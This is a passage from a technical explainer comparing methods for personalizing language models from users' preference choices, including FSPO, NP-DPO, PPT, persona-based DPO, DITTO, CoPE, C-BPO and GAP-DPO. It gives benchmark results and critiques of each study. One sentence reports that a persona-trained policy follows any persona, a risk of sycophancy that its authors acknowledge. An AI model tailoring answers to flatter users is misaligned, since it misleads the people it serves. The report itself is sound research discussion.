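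Singh and colleagues also needed each persona to choose consistently. A short persona doesn't settle most questions, so a model labelling on its behalf may prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and steakhouses in the next. They therefore had GPT-4o go through a set of response pairs for each persona. When the description didn't decide a pair, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a sentence to the description that would justify the choice. This reduced the unpredictability of the labels from about that of a 65/35 vote to about that of a 97/3 vote. Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks also keep personas from being stereotypes of their demographic group. However, the added preferences may not fit together the way a real person's do.

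Finally, they checked how often personas disagreed and regenerated data where the disagreement was too high. Without some overlap between personas, nothing the policy learned from one user would help it with the next.

### Results on synthetic users

The policy was Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. For the main test, Singh and colleagues used Roleplay personas and questions that were not in the training data. GPT-4o read the persona's description and chose between each system's response and one from the original Llama model.

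| System | Information about the user | Win rate against the original Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Target reward scores in the prompt | 53.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | Labelled pairs | 62.8 |
| Original Llama, prompted with examples | Labelled pairs | 63.2 |
| IPO on pooled choices | None | 72.4 |
| FSPO with DPO | Labelled pairs | 81.3 |
| FSPO with IPO | Labelled pairs | 82.6 |
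| FSPO with IPO and a written description | Labelled pairs | 90.3 |
| Original Llama, prompted with the true persona | Full description | 90.9 |

FSPO beat every other method that worked from the labelled pairs, including one that trains a separate reward model. But IPO on pooled choices, which has no information about the user, also beat every personalized baseline in the table except the one given the true persona. Pooled training accounts for 22.4 of the 32.6 points that FSPO gained over an even split. With real people in *PRISM-X*, most of P-DPO's gain also came from training on everyone's preferences.

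The written description did nearly as well as the prompt that contained the true persona. Singh and colleagues treat that prompt as an upper bound, but the model that received it had no preference training. A model with both the true persona and the pooled training might well score higher. GPT-4o also judged the responses by the same kind of persona-based comparison that produced the training labels, so the test favours methods trained on those labels.

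Singh and colleagues also varied the number of examples in the prompt and the share of each user's data that they used for training:

| Examples in the prompt | Win rate (%) | Share of data used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7 | 10% | 70.1 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 25% | 69.5 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 50% | 78.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 100% | 82.6 |

The FSPO paper describes both trends as monotonic, but results were slightly worse with a quarter of the data than with a tenth. In the left half of the table, FSPO with four examples did no better than pooled IPO with none (72.1% against 72.4%), so on this test personalization began to help somewhere between four and eight examples. Four yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 kinds of user, and eight can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256.

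FSPO also did best on two smaller tasks. One asked for film and book reviews in a user's style, either positive or negative and either concise or verbose. On combinations of styles missing from the training data, FSPO with eight examples scored 73.6%, against 59.1% for prompting alone, and adding a description raised its score to 84.6%. The other task asked for explanations suited to the user's educational level. Prompting with examples already scored 92.4% on the easier version and 81.4% on a harder one with 550 users, and FSPO raised these to 97.8% and 91.8%. The smaller gains there are less surprising, because a model can infer someone's level of schooling fairly well from a few examples without special training.

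### Results with real people

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on 50 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person first chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and these choices went into the prompt. They then chose between a response from FSPO and one from another model for each of 11 new questions. Nine fixed pairs allow only 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of choices, so the team could generate the responses for every set in advance.

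Participants preferred FSPO to the original Llama model 68.2% of the time, and to a model with supervised fine-tuning on diverse viewpoints 72.3% of the time. To rule out some simpler explanations, Singh and colleagues asked the original model for responses of similar length, in paragraphs like FSPO's, and matched the number of viewpoints in the two responses. A statistical test found the result very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test assumed that all answers were independent, even though each person gave 11.

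The study lacks the most important comparison here, which is with pooled IPO. GPT-4o judged pooled IPO better than the original Llama 72.4% of the time, even though pooled IPO used no user information, so a 68.2% win rate among real people doesn't show that they were responding to the personalization. The study does show that a policy trained on invented people's choices can please real people. To show that tailoring responses to each person helps, Singh and colleagues would need to give some participants responses based on someone else's nine choices.

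Singh and colleagues also trained FSPO on the real choices in PRISM, where its implicit reward predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, against 61.7% for pooled IPO. This is a far larger gain than P-DPO's embeddings showed on real people, and would be strong evidence for FSPO if it held up. But they give only these two figures, and don't report how they divided each participant's choices between the prompt and the test. A PRISM participant rated up to four answers to one opening message, which makes up to six pairs. If some of those pairs were in the prompt and others in the test, the policy could have inferred part of the ranking from the examples without learning anything about the person's general taste.

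*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of control that FSPO lacks, run on a simpler related method. The method kept the language model frozen and searched automatically for a better version of a single written instruction, shared by all users, that told the model how to turn a user's history into a persona. The control repeated the search with each user's history swapped for someone else's. The score that guided the search was statistically the same either way, so it could not have been rewarding real adaptation to users. On 200 new users for each of two tasks, assigning categories and predicting ratings, the resulting instruction did no better than the handwritten one that the search started from.

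This shows how a system can seem to have learned to adapt when it has only learned to follow better instructions. It isn't direct evidence against FSPO, which changes the model's weights, learns from each choice separately, and clearly beat a pooled model on synthetic users. Byrne and colleagues also found that, on the rating task, putting the user's most relevant past ratings in the prompt worked much better than any persona, whereas a written description helped FSPO. The tasks may explain the difference, since a short description can convey that someone loves the outdoors but not exactly how generous they are with four-star ratings.

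### Turning the choices into a vector

In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) compress the user's choices into a vector instead of putting them in the prompt. Their method, NP-DPO, uses this vector to alter the policy's internal activations. NP stands for neural process, a type of meta-learning model that can take any number of observations as input.

The first part is a set encoder, which turns a user's pairs into one vector z of 256 numbers. A separate, frozen eight-billion-parameter Llama model converts each response, together with its prompt, into 4,096 numbers. For each pair, the encoder joins the numbers for the chosen and rejected responses, in that order, and shrinks them to 256. An attention layer then lets the pairs influence each other, and the encoder adds up the results and passes the sum through a small network. Because the encoder adds up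 the results, the order of the pairs doesn't affect z, and z has the same size for one pair or ten.

The second part uses z to adjust the policy. If o_m is the output of the policy's m-th attention block, the adjusted output is

$$o'_m=\gamma_m(z)\cdot o_m+\delta_m(z)$$

γ_m(z) and δ_m(z) are lists with one number for each entry of o_m, each computed from z by a learned linear map. The first list scales the entries and the second shifts them. A scale of 1 and a shift of 0 leave an entry unchanged, while a scale of 0 removes whatever the block computed there. Scaling a block's output has the same effect as scaling the rows of the weight matrix that produces it, so Kobalczyk and colleagues call the network that computes the scales and shifts a hypernetwork. All users share the same stored weights, but the policy runs as if those weights were slightly different for each user.

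Training resembles FSPO's. Each step samples a user, gives the encoder between zero and six of that user's pairs, and applies the DPO loss to other pairs from the same user. The gradient updates the encoder, the maps to γ and δ, and a LoRA adapter on the policy. The reference policy never receives z.

To test this, Kobalczyk and colleagues took a dataset in which each response has a score for helpfulness and another for honesty. Half of their simulated users always chose the more helpful response and half the more honest one, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the two types would disagree. Ordinary DPO did no better than 50% accuracy, the most it can achieve on such data. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the accuracy of NP-DPO's implicit reward rose as the encoder received more pairs, similar to the pattern for a reward model with the same encoder.

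The test is easy in one respect, because a single pair is enough in principle to tell the two types apart when they always disagree. In real data, people with different priorities mostly agree, and a pair that everyone would label the same way gives the encoder no information about the user. The test also measured only how well the policy ranks existing responses. P-DPO's empty summaries show that good ranking doesn't guarantee good writing, so it's still unclear how useful NP-DPO is for generating text. Kobalczyk and colleagues call the scaling and shifting a prototype.

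Unlike FSPO, NP-DPO uses no prompt space for the user's choices, however many there are. However, whatever the encoder leaves out of the 256 numbers is lost, whereas a policy with the pairs in its prompt can attend to the exact words of an earlier choice when a similar question comes up. Putting the pairs in the prompt also builds on an ability that language models already have, since prompting with examples gave some personalization without any training in Singh and colleagues' test. NP-DPO's encoder and its links to the policy have to learn everything from the preference data. In this version, encoding the pairs for a two-billion-parameter policy also requires a frozen model four times the policy's size.

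### Learning as the conversation goes on

With FSPO, a new user labels some pairs of responses before getting the first personalized answer. *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (Lau, Choi and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Preference Pretrained Transformer (PPT), which collects the labels as the user asks questions. At each turn, the policy produces two responses to the user's question and the user picks one. The program then adds the question, both responses and the choice to the policy's context for later turns. This history is empty for the first question.

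The training loss is DPO with that history as an extra input, averaged over groups of users with different preferences. Lau and colleagues derived it from an objective in which the policy generates its own history, and so could gain by offering pairs that reveal a lot about the user. That objective is hard to optimize because the training data changes whenever the policy does, so they used histories from the reference policy instead, which makes the problem an ordinary classification task. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it removes any incentive to offer informative pairs, so PPT learns only to use the comparisons it is given.

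Lau and colleagues tested it on a toy problem rather than on a language model. Each question was a list of three random numbers with four possible responses, and each of three groups of users had its own fixed ranking of the responses. A small six-layer transformer had 15 turns to work out what a user liked. It earned more reward as the turns went by and outperformed Personalized Soups, Jang and colleagues' method of averaging the weights of separately trained policies. It also did well for a user whose preferences were a mixture of the three groups', although no such user appeared in training. But a user's group determined the ranking, so most of the problem was to work out which of three rankings applied, and a handful of comparisons can be enough for that. The experiment doesn't show whether the same loop works with real conversations, where a user's choice on one topic may be a poor guide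 to their choice on the next.

### Describing who would prefer each response

*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary preference data with no record of who chose what. For each pair, a large language model is prompted to guess what kind of person would prefer the chosen response and what kind would prefer the rejected one. Each guess is a one-sentence persona, such as "The user is direct and to-the-point, preferring concise and specific information sources." The trained policy then receives a persona with the prompt.

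The guessed personas were usually sensible. When GPT-4o read a persona written by Llama 3.1 405B, it picked the response the persona was meant to explain 91% of the time, and it agreed with human judges on 90% of a sample of these verdicts. Three PhD students rated the personas for rejected responses about as plausible as those for chosen responses, but thought they described fewer people. In BeaverTails, a dataset of questions about sensitive topics, the personas for chosen responses tended to include words such as "meticulous", and those for rejected responses words such as "concise". Here too, people who like short answers seem to be in the minority.

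Balepur and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with the DPO loss, using the prompt and the persona of the chosen response as the input. They trained it separately on three small datasets of 328 to 2,449 pairs each. Unlike in FSPO, the chosen response in a pair is the same for every user. Training still encourages the policy to use the persona, because the persona helps predict which features the chosen response will have.

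They then compared this policy with one trained with ordinary DPO, giving both the same persona in the prompt. An automatic judge decided which response was better and which fitted the persona better. The summary score averages the two results, where 0 means an even split and 100 means the persona-trained policy won every comparison that wasn't a tie. The score averaged 13.4 for personas that would prefer the usual chosen response, and about 23 for those that would prefer the usually rejected one. So ordinary DPO was already fairly good at following common tastes, but had more trouble with uncommon ones even when the prompt stated them. Most of the gap between the two scores comes from one dataset of general dialogue, though, and in two of the five comparisons, personas with common tastes gained more.

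Surprisingly, Balepur and colleagues found that DPO often got worse overall when they trained on rejected responses, treating each as the correct answer for the person who would prefer it. Their explanation is that a persona can account for why somebody would prefer a response without making it a good response for that person. Somebody who wants brevity may prefer a short, poor answer to a long, good one, but would be better served by a short, good one. Training on that pair with DPO teaches the policy to imitate the short answer's flaws as well as its brevity. The same problem could affect any method that learns from a minority's choices between mediocre options. The policy did better when it learned from good responses how to follow a persona, then applied that skill to unusual personas.

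Balepur and colleagues also asked eight students to write 144 personas and rate the two policies' responses. The persona-trained policy was significantly better at personalization on BeaverTails questions, without losing quality, and slightly better on the dialogue dataset. However, the policy follows any persona it receives, even one that should not influence the answer. Balepur and colleagues recognize this as a risk of sycophancy.

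Their method can use a new user's choices only after something else turns them into a persona. FSPO's description step does this, so the two approaches complement each other.

### What each method needs from a newcomer

| | FSPO | NP-DPO | PPT | DPO with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for each user | Labelled pairs, or a description based on them | A vector of 256 numbers | Every comparison so far | A sentence or so of text |
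| Added to the prompt | N questions with two responses each | Nothing | A history that grows each turn | The persona |
| With no examples | Not tested | Part of training | The starting point of every conversation | A default persona |

None of the four methods has to keep separate weights for each user. P-DPO's individualized layout needs 40,960 numbers per user, while NP-DPO needs 256. To update a user's vector with new choices later, NP-DPO must also keep the earlier pairs or their encodings, because its attention layer processes all the pairs together.

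FSPO has the longest prompts. The sample pair that Singh and colleagues print has responses of about 90 words, and eight such pairs would add around 1,400 words to every question. If the responses were 250 words long, the average for FSPO's own responses, the pairs would add 4,000. Singh and colleagues suggest storing the written description, which would be much shorter than the pairs, and reusing it for every question. PPT's history grows with each choice the user makes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that longer context windows make methods of this kind more practical.

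New users with no history are a separate problem. FSPO was trained with four or eight examples, so an empty prompt would be unlike its training data, and it reached only 65.7% even with one example. A pooled policy would be better until the system has enough of the user's choices. NP-DPO's training included some cases without examples, and it should behave like a pooled policy in them. Kobalczyk and colleagues confirmed this only for a reward model with the same kind of encoder, on artificial data, where accuracy without examples was 75.2%, against 75% for a pooled model. The persona method can use a fixed default persona. Balepur and colleagues wrote one for each dataset, based on words typical of chosen responses, and it improved results on two of the three datasets.

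Researchers continued to treat users as tasks in 2026, partly in work on reward models. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a shared starting point for personal reward models that can be fitted to a new user in a few gradient steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) replaces the gradient steps with an encoder that estimates a new user's weights on a set of shared reward functions in a single pass, much as NP-DPO's encoder does for a policy.

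*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) also trains across users, but it updates the weights for each one. It learns a starting point from which a few gradient steps on a new user's data improve the model substantially. The method's win rate rose from 54.7% with no examples from the relevant subject area to 66.9% with one, and with three examples it reached about 90% of its ten-example performance. With five examples, the full method won 73.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a version that supplied the user's information only as text. Most of that gain came from the weight updates, and the rest came from extra learned vectors for each subject area. These results suggest that a short training run on a new user's few choices may be worthwhile after all, at least if the model has been prepared for it.

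## How is a separate adapter trained on one user's data?

A developer can also give each user their own adapter and train it only on that user's data. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) do this with ordinary supervised learning in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* and call the method One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA and prompt tuning. Later work that trains such adapters with DPO mostly starts from an OPPU adapter.

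OPPU has two stages. The developer first trains a LoRA adapter on other people's examples of a task, such as writing headlines, and merges it into the base model. All users share the resulting model. The developer then freezes this shared model, adds a new adapter for one user, and trains only that adapter to make the texts in the user's history more probable. If the history doesn't match the task, the adapter just learns to predict the next word in the user's texts. This happens, for example, when the task is to paraphrase a tweet and the history contains only the user's own tweets.

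### The LaMP and LongLaMP benchmarks

Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark by Alireza Salemi and colleagues. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) describes its three classification tasks and four writing tasks. Researchers usually skip one of the writing tasks because its data are private. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes the benchmark's two data splits: the user split tests a model on people who were not in the training data, while the time split trains on people's early histories and tests on what they did later. OPPU needs a history for each test user, so Tan and colleagues used the time split and picked the 100 people with the longest histories. LongLaMP, by Ishita Kumar and colleagues, adds longer texts: abstracts of scientific papers, product reviews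 and Reddit posts.

Both benchmarks score the model's writing by its overlap with what the person wrote, usually using ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-1 is twice the number of words the two texts share, divided by their combined length. ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

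*Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a headline written by an OPPU adapter. The journalist had written "Michael H. Rohde, German Photographer, Shoots Breathtaking Series 'Below The Floor' (PHOTOS)", which is 12 words. The adapter's headline has 15 words and shares four of them ("below", "the", "floor" and "series"), so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 4 / (12 + 15), or 0.30. Three of the shared words are in the same order in both headlines, so its ROUGE-L is 0.22.

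Tan and colleagues compared OPPU with retrieval, which puts the most relevant items from the user's history into the prompt. The base model was Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

| LaMP task and measure | No user data | Four retrieved items | OPPU adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a citation (accuracy) | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| Categorizing news (accuracy) | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
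| Tagging films (accuracy) | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Predicting star ratings (error, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Titles of papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Paraphrasing tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

The adapter helped on every task, but retrieval alone did better on five of the seven. The adapter has an advantage when the history contains nothing similar to the current question. To test this, Tan and colleagues limited each history to the 100 items least similar to the question. On the citation task, accuracy with one retrieved item fell from 0.659 to 0.626, below that of the model with no user data, while the adapter's accuracy stayed at 0.683.

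### A history contains no rejected responses

Supervised learning raises the probability of what the user wrote, but it doesn't directly lower the probability of any particular alternative. DPO raises the probability of a preferred response and lowers that of a rejected one, which might teach the adapter what distinguishes the user's writing from generic writing. But DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, and a user's history has only one. The journalist's history contains the headline she wrote for the article, but not one she would have turned down.

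So the rejected responses have to come from somewhere else. Researchers have taken them from the model itself and from other users.

### The model's own outputs as rejected responses

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, assume that anything the user wrote is better than anything the model writes. Their method, DITTO, needs fewer than ten demonstrations, which can be texts the user wrote from scratch, edited model outputs, or responses the user liked in the past. Training goes like this:

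1. The program briefly fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations with supervised learning. The result is both the starting policy and the reference policy, which then stays fixed.
2. The current policy writes several responses to the prompt of each demonstration.
3. The program ranks the demonstrations first, then the newest policy's responses, then those of earlier versions, with the oldest last. It draws preference pairs from this ranking.
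4. It updates the policy with the DPO loss and returns to step 2.

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a response from the current policy, 20% compare one with a response from an earlier version, and 10% compare responses from a later and an earlier version. The older responses are included to prevent overfitting. If training lowered the probability of only the current policy's responses, the policy could return to mistakes it had already corrected. If training lowered the probability of everything except a handful of demonstrations, the policy could memorize them. The last 10% of pairs treat the later response as better, which assumes that the policy improves in every round. Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually did, but this isn't guaranteed.

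DITTO's main assumption, that the user's demonstrations are better than the policy's responses, also becomes less accurate as training succeeds. Once the policy writes the user's emails well, some of its responses will be as good as the demonstrations, but DITTO still labels them as rejected. Shaikh and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the policy can even surpass the demonstrations.

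With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, DITTO's average win rate on writing by particular authors was 11 percentage points higher than that of supervised fine-tuning and 33.4 points higher than that of prompting with examples. The team also asked 16 people to edit emails written by GPT-4 and used the edited emails as demonstrations. On this email task, DITTO's win rate was 12 points higher than that of supervised fine-tuning and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the participants had written themselves.

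### Choosing the response least like the user

Bu and colleagues' method, CoPE, also takes rejected responses from the model, but it selects them by score. It starts from a user's OPPU adapter. For each item in the user's history, the task-adapted model writes three responses without that adapter. CoPE scores each response by log(π_user/π_base), where π_user and π_base are the task-adapted model with and without the adapter. This score is the implicit reward from DPO without the factor β. DPO then trains the adapter further, using the user's own text as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

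The weakness of this selection is that it uses the adapter's own ranking to choose the rejected response, the one ranked least like the user. Supervised training has already raised the probability of the user's text, so the adapter probably ranks many of the pairs correctly by a wide margin before DPO starts. Such pairs contribute little to DPO training.

CoPE also uses the implicit reward while generating text. At each step it considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most likely token under the adapted model, π_user. It then picks the one with the highest value of log π_user − λ·log π_base, where π_base is the model without the adapter and λ is 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the benchmark. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.36 with the adapter, and 0.50 and 0.10 without it. With λ = 0.3, their scores are −0.71 and −0.33, so CoPE picks the second token, which is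 more distinctive of this user. This requires running both models for every token.

For the photography article, CoPE's headline shared eight words with the journalist's instead of four, which raised its ROUGE-1 to 0.53. The extra words were the photographer's name and "(PHOTOS)". The tag looks like one of the journalist's habits, but any model could have taken the name from the article.

Bu and colleagues also tested the two parts of CoPE separately. On abstracts, OPPU scored 0.378 on ROUGE-1. Adding only DPO raised this to 0.386, changing only how tokens are chosen raised it to 0.385, and doing both raised it to 0.392. On headlines, adding only DPO left ROUGE-1 unchanged at 0.203.

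### Other users' texts as rejected responses

Other people's histories contain many texts that this user did not write, but those texts answer different prompts, so they don't form preference pairs with the user's own texts. KTO, by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, and BCO, by Seungjae Jung and colleagues, don't need pairs because they learn from single responses marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. BCO compares each response's implicit reward s(y) with a reference point δ, halfway between the average implicit rewards of the approved and disapproved responses. The loss is −log σ(s(y) − δ) for an approved response and −log σ(δ − s(y)) for a disapproved one.

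Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, apply this to personalization by labeling the user's own texts as good and other users' texts as bad. But most of what other people write is good too. Their headlines, like this user's, are grammatical, mention the subject and are about the right length, so training against them penalizes skills that everyone shares. In DPO, the features shared by two responses to the same prompt largely cancel when the loss subtracts one implicit reward from the other, but much less cancels when the texts are unrelated.

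Ma and colleagues' method, C-BPO, corrects for the overlap:

$$L_{\text{pos}}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\big(0,\;L_{\text{aux}}-\alpha\,L_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

L_pos is the average loss on the user's own texts with a thumbs-up, and L_aux is the average loss on other users' texts with a thumbs-down. L_tar is the average loss the user's own texts would have with a thumbs-down. The number α, which is unrelated to P-DPO's α, is an estimate of how much of the other users' data this user might have written.

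Suppose a user writes only clear, factual headlines. Of every 100 headlines by other people, 60 are of the same kind and 40 are sensational questions that she would never write. The policy already favours clear headlines, so a thumbs-down label on one gives a loss of 2.0, compared with 0.5 for a sensational question. L_aux is therefore 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4. Most of that loss comes from clear headlines, so BCO can reduce it fastest by making them less probable, even though they are the only kind this user writes.

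C-BPO uses her own headlines to work out how much of the loss comes from the overlap. They are all clear, so L_tar is 2.0. With α = 0.6, the subtraction gives 1.4 − 0.6 × 2.0 = 0.2, and dividing by 1 − α gives 0.5. That is the average loss on the breathless headlines, the same result as removing the clear ones from the other users' data by hand. Without the max(0, …), the adapter could keep lowering the loss by overfitting to the user's own texts, because L_tar grows without limit as the policy becomes more confident about them.

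The method derives from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier when only some of the positive examples are labelled. It works exactly when other people's texts are a mixture of texts like the user's and texts unlike them, as in the example. Real texts don't divide so neatly. If half of everybody's headlines were plain and the other half had a personal quirk, plain headlines would make up the same share of the user's headlines as of other people's. The subtraction and the division would then cancel each other out for plain headlines, and C-BPO would push against them as hard as BCO does. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they are adapting the assumption, and argue that it holds for features that users share rather than for whole texts.

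To estimate α, they train a small classifier to distinguish the user's texts from other people's. They then divide its average score on other people's texts by its average score on held-out texts by the user. If those averages were 0.24 and 0.8, α would be 0.3.

### Results on five writing tasks

Ma and colleagues report the following scores with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each task has one row for ROUGE-1 and one for ROUGE-L.

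| Task and measure | Original model | Task-adapted model | OPPU | CoPE | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | 0.341 | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Abstracts, ROUGE-L | 0.186 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.269 |
| Reviews, ROUGE-1 | 0.287 | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reviews, ROUGE-L | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.154 |
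| Reddit posts, ROUGE-1 | 0.246 | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| Reddit posts, ROUGE-L | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.119 | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.105 | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.173 | 0.179 | 0.198 |
| Titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.409 | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |
| Titles, ROUGE-L | 0.324 | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.443 | 0.481 |

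KTO and BCO scored below OPPU on ROUGE-1 in all five tasks, so using other users' texts without the correction made results worse. C-BPO had the highest score on every task and metric except ROUGE-L on Reddit posts, where CoPE scored slightly higher. The figures for OPPU and CoPE are identical to those in Bu and colleagues' paper, so Ma and colleagues apparently copied them rather than rerunning the methods. Differences in training setup could account for some of C-BPO's lead.

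On headlines and titles, most of the improvement over the original model came from adapting to the task, which uses no data from the user. On titles, the supervised personal adapter made the score slightly worse. On the longer texts, personal training mattered more than task adaptation.

Ma and colleagues also varied the amount of data for the 40 test users with the longest histories. When they used less than about half of each history, training on 1.5 texts from other users for each of the user's own texts worked worse than using equal numbers. The larger ratio helped only when they used more of the history. It also needs a stable reference point, δ, so C-BPO keeps separate running averages for the two groups to stop the larger one from pulling δ towards it. Without these separate averages, the method did worse than OPPU when the history was short and the ratio was 1.5.

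Another test varied how similar the other users' texts were to the target user's. KTO and BCO did clearly worse when the texts were similar, and stayed below the supervised adapter even when they were very different. C-BPO improved on the supervised adapter in both cases, most when the texts were very different. The best α was higher for similar texts, as the theory predicts. BCO also sharply reduced the probability of texts by users similar to the target user. C-BPO reduced it less, which is direct evidence that the correction protects some of what users share.

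C-BPO needs access to other users' raw histories. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation, since it rules out training on a user's own device.

### Choosing pairs by what they do for the user

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss can keep falling while the responses get worse for the user, which they call personalization divergence. They propose training only on pairs for which a DPO update also increases the user's utility, q(y), a score for how good response y is for that user.

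To see when this happens, let g(y) be the gradient of log π_θ(y|x), the direction in which to change the weights to make y more probable. The policy's expected utility is the average of q(y) over its responses. Sampling just the two responses in a pair gives a rough estimate of its gradient, proportional to

$$q(y_w)\,g(y_w)+q(y_l)\,g(y_l)$$

The DPO update for the same pair moves the weights in the direction

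$$\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,\big(g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big)$$

where z is the margin by which the policy already favours y_w. A small DPO step raises expected utility if the two directions have a positive inner product. Jin and colleagues assume that the gradients of two different responses are nearly at right angles and have about the same length. The inner product is then roughly proportional to

$$(1-\sigma(z))\,\big(q(y_w)-q(y_l)\big)$$

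The method therefore needs no gradients to select pairs. It gives higher scores to pairs in which one response is much more useful than the other and the policy doesn't yet favor the more useful one. Suppose one pair has a utility gap of 0.30 and a margin of 2, and another has a gap of 0.20 and a margin of −0.5, so the policy ranks the second pair wrongly. Their scores are 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.036 and 0.62 × 0.20 = 0.124, so the method picks the second pair.

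The algorithm, GAP-DPO, works as follows:

1. For each prompt in the training data, the task-adapted model writes ten responses.
2. The program scores each response by its ROUGE overlap with what the user actually wrote. This score is q.
3. It picks the pair of responses with the highest value of the expression above.
4. It trains the policy on these pairs with ordinary DPO for five epochs. Selecting new pairs after each epoch brought no clear benefit.

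Both responses now come from the model, and the user's own text is used only to score them. The paper isn't clear about how step 3 gets its margin. In the main derivation, z measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, which is zero for every pair before training. The rule would then pick the responses with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores. Jin and colleagues also test that simpler version, and it does almost as well as the full one. An appendix defines z without the reference policy, which would make the two versions different from the start.

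The main experiments train one policy for all users, with examples from the user's history in the prompt. Another version trains one adapter per user. The table shows ROUGE-1 for both, using Llama 2 7B and 50 users. DICE, by Changyu Chen and colleagues, picks the responses with the highest and lowest implicit reward.

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, shared policy | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 |
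| Supervised, per-user adapters (OPPU) | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 |
| CoPE's pairs, shared policy | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 |
| CoPE's pairs, per-user adapters | 0.370 | 0.420 | 0.200 |
| DICE's pairs, shared policy | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 |
| DICE's pairs, per-user adapters | 0.373 | 0.463 | 0.232 |
| GAP-DPO, shared policy | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 |
| GAP-DPO, per-user adapters | 0.391 | 0.482 | 0.242 |

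GAP-DPO did better with one shared policy than with a separate adapter for each user. Jin and colleagues suspect that each user has too little data for reliable preference training. If so, better preference pairs matter more than separate adapters.

Training on CoPE's pairs gave worse per-user adapters than supervised training in Jin and colleagues' experiments, whereas Bu and colleagues found a small improvement. In their main runs, Jin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher than Bu and colleagues did, trained for more epochs, and left out CoPE's method of choosing tokens. It may be easy to overtrain when using DPO on artificial pairs.

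GAP-DPO also has an advantage over the other methods because it selects pairs with ROUGE, the same measure that the test uses. This is legitimate, since it never sees the test texts, but some of the gain may be specific to ROUGE. The baseline scores are uncertain too. On a fourth dataset, of book reviews, OPPU's ROUGE-1 is 0.339 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.365 in another. GAP-DPO's score of 0.386 beats both, but the supervised adapter is slightly ahead on ROUGE-L in the second comparison (0.178 against 0.176).

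### How large the gains are, and what overlap misses

With an adapter for each user, preference training raised ROUGE-1 above OPPU's by 0.002 to 0.016 with CoPE, 0.012 to 0.034 with C-BPO and 0.015 to 0.022 with GAP-DPO. In a ten-word headline, one more word in common with the journalist's version adds about 0.1, so C-BPO's gain on headlines is about one more matching word in every eight headlines, and CoPE's is one in every fifty. On 150-word abstracts, C-BPO's gain is about three more matching words per abstract. Relative gains look larger, especially on ROUGE-L, where C-BPO's average improvement over OPPU is about 12%. Gains were also larger with other base models. With Llama 3.1, CoPE raised ROUGE-L on abstracts from 0.202 to 0.261.

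ROUGE does not measure whether a reader would notice such differences. It compares the output only with the headline the journalist published, though she could have written many other good ones for the same article. A headline in exactly her style gets no credit if it uses different words, while matching words get full credit even if they have nothing to do with style, such as a photographer's name.

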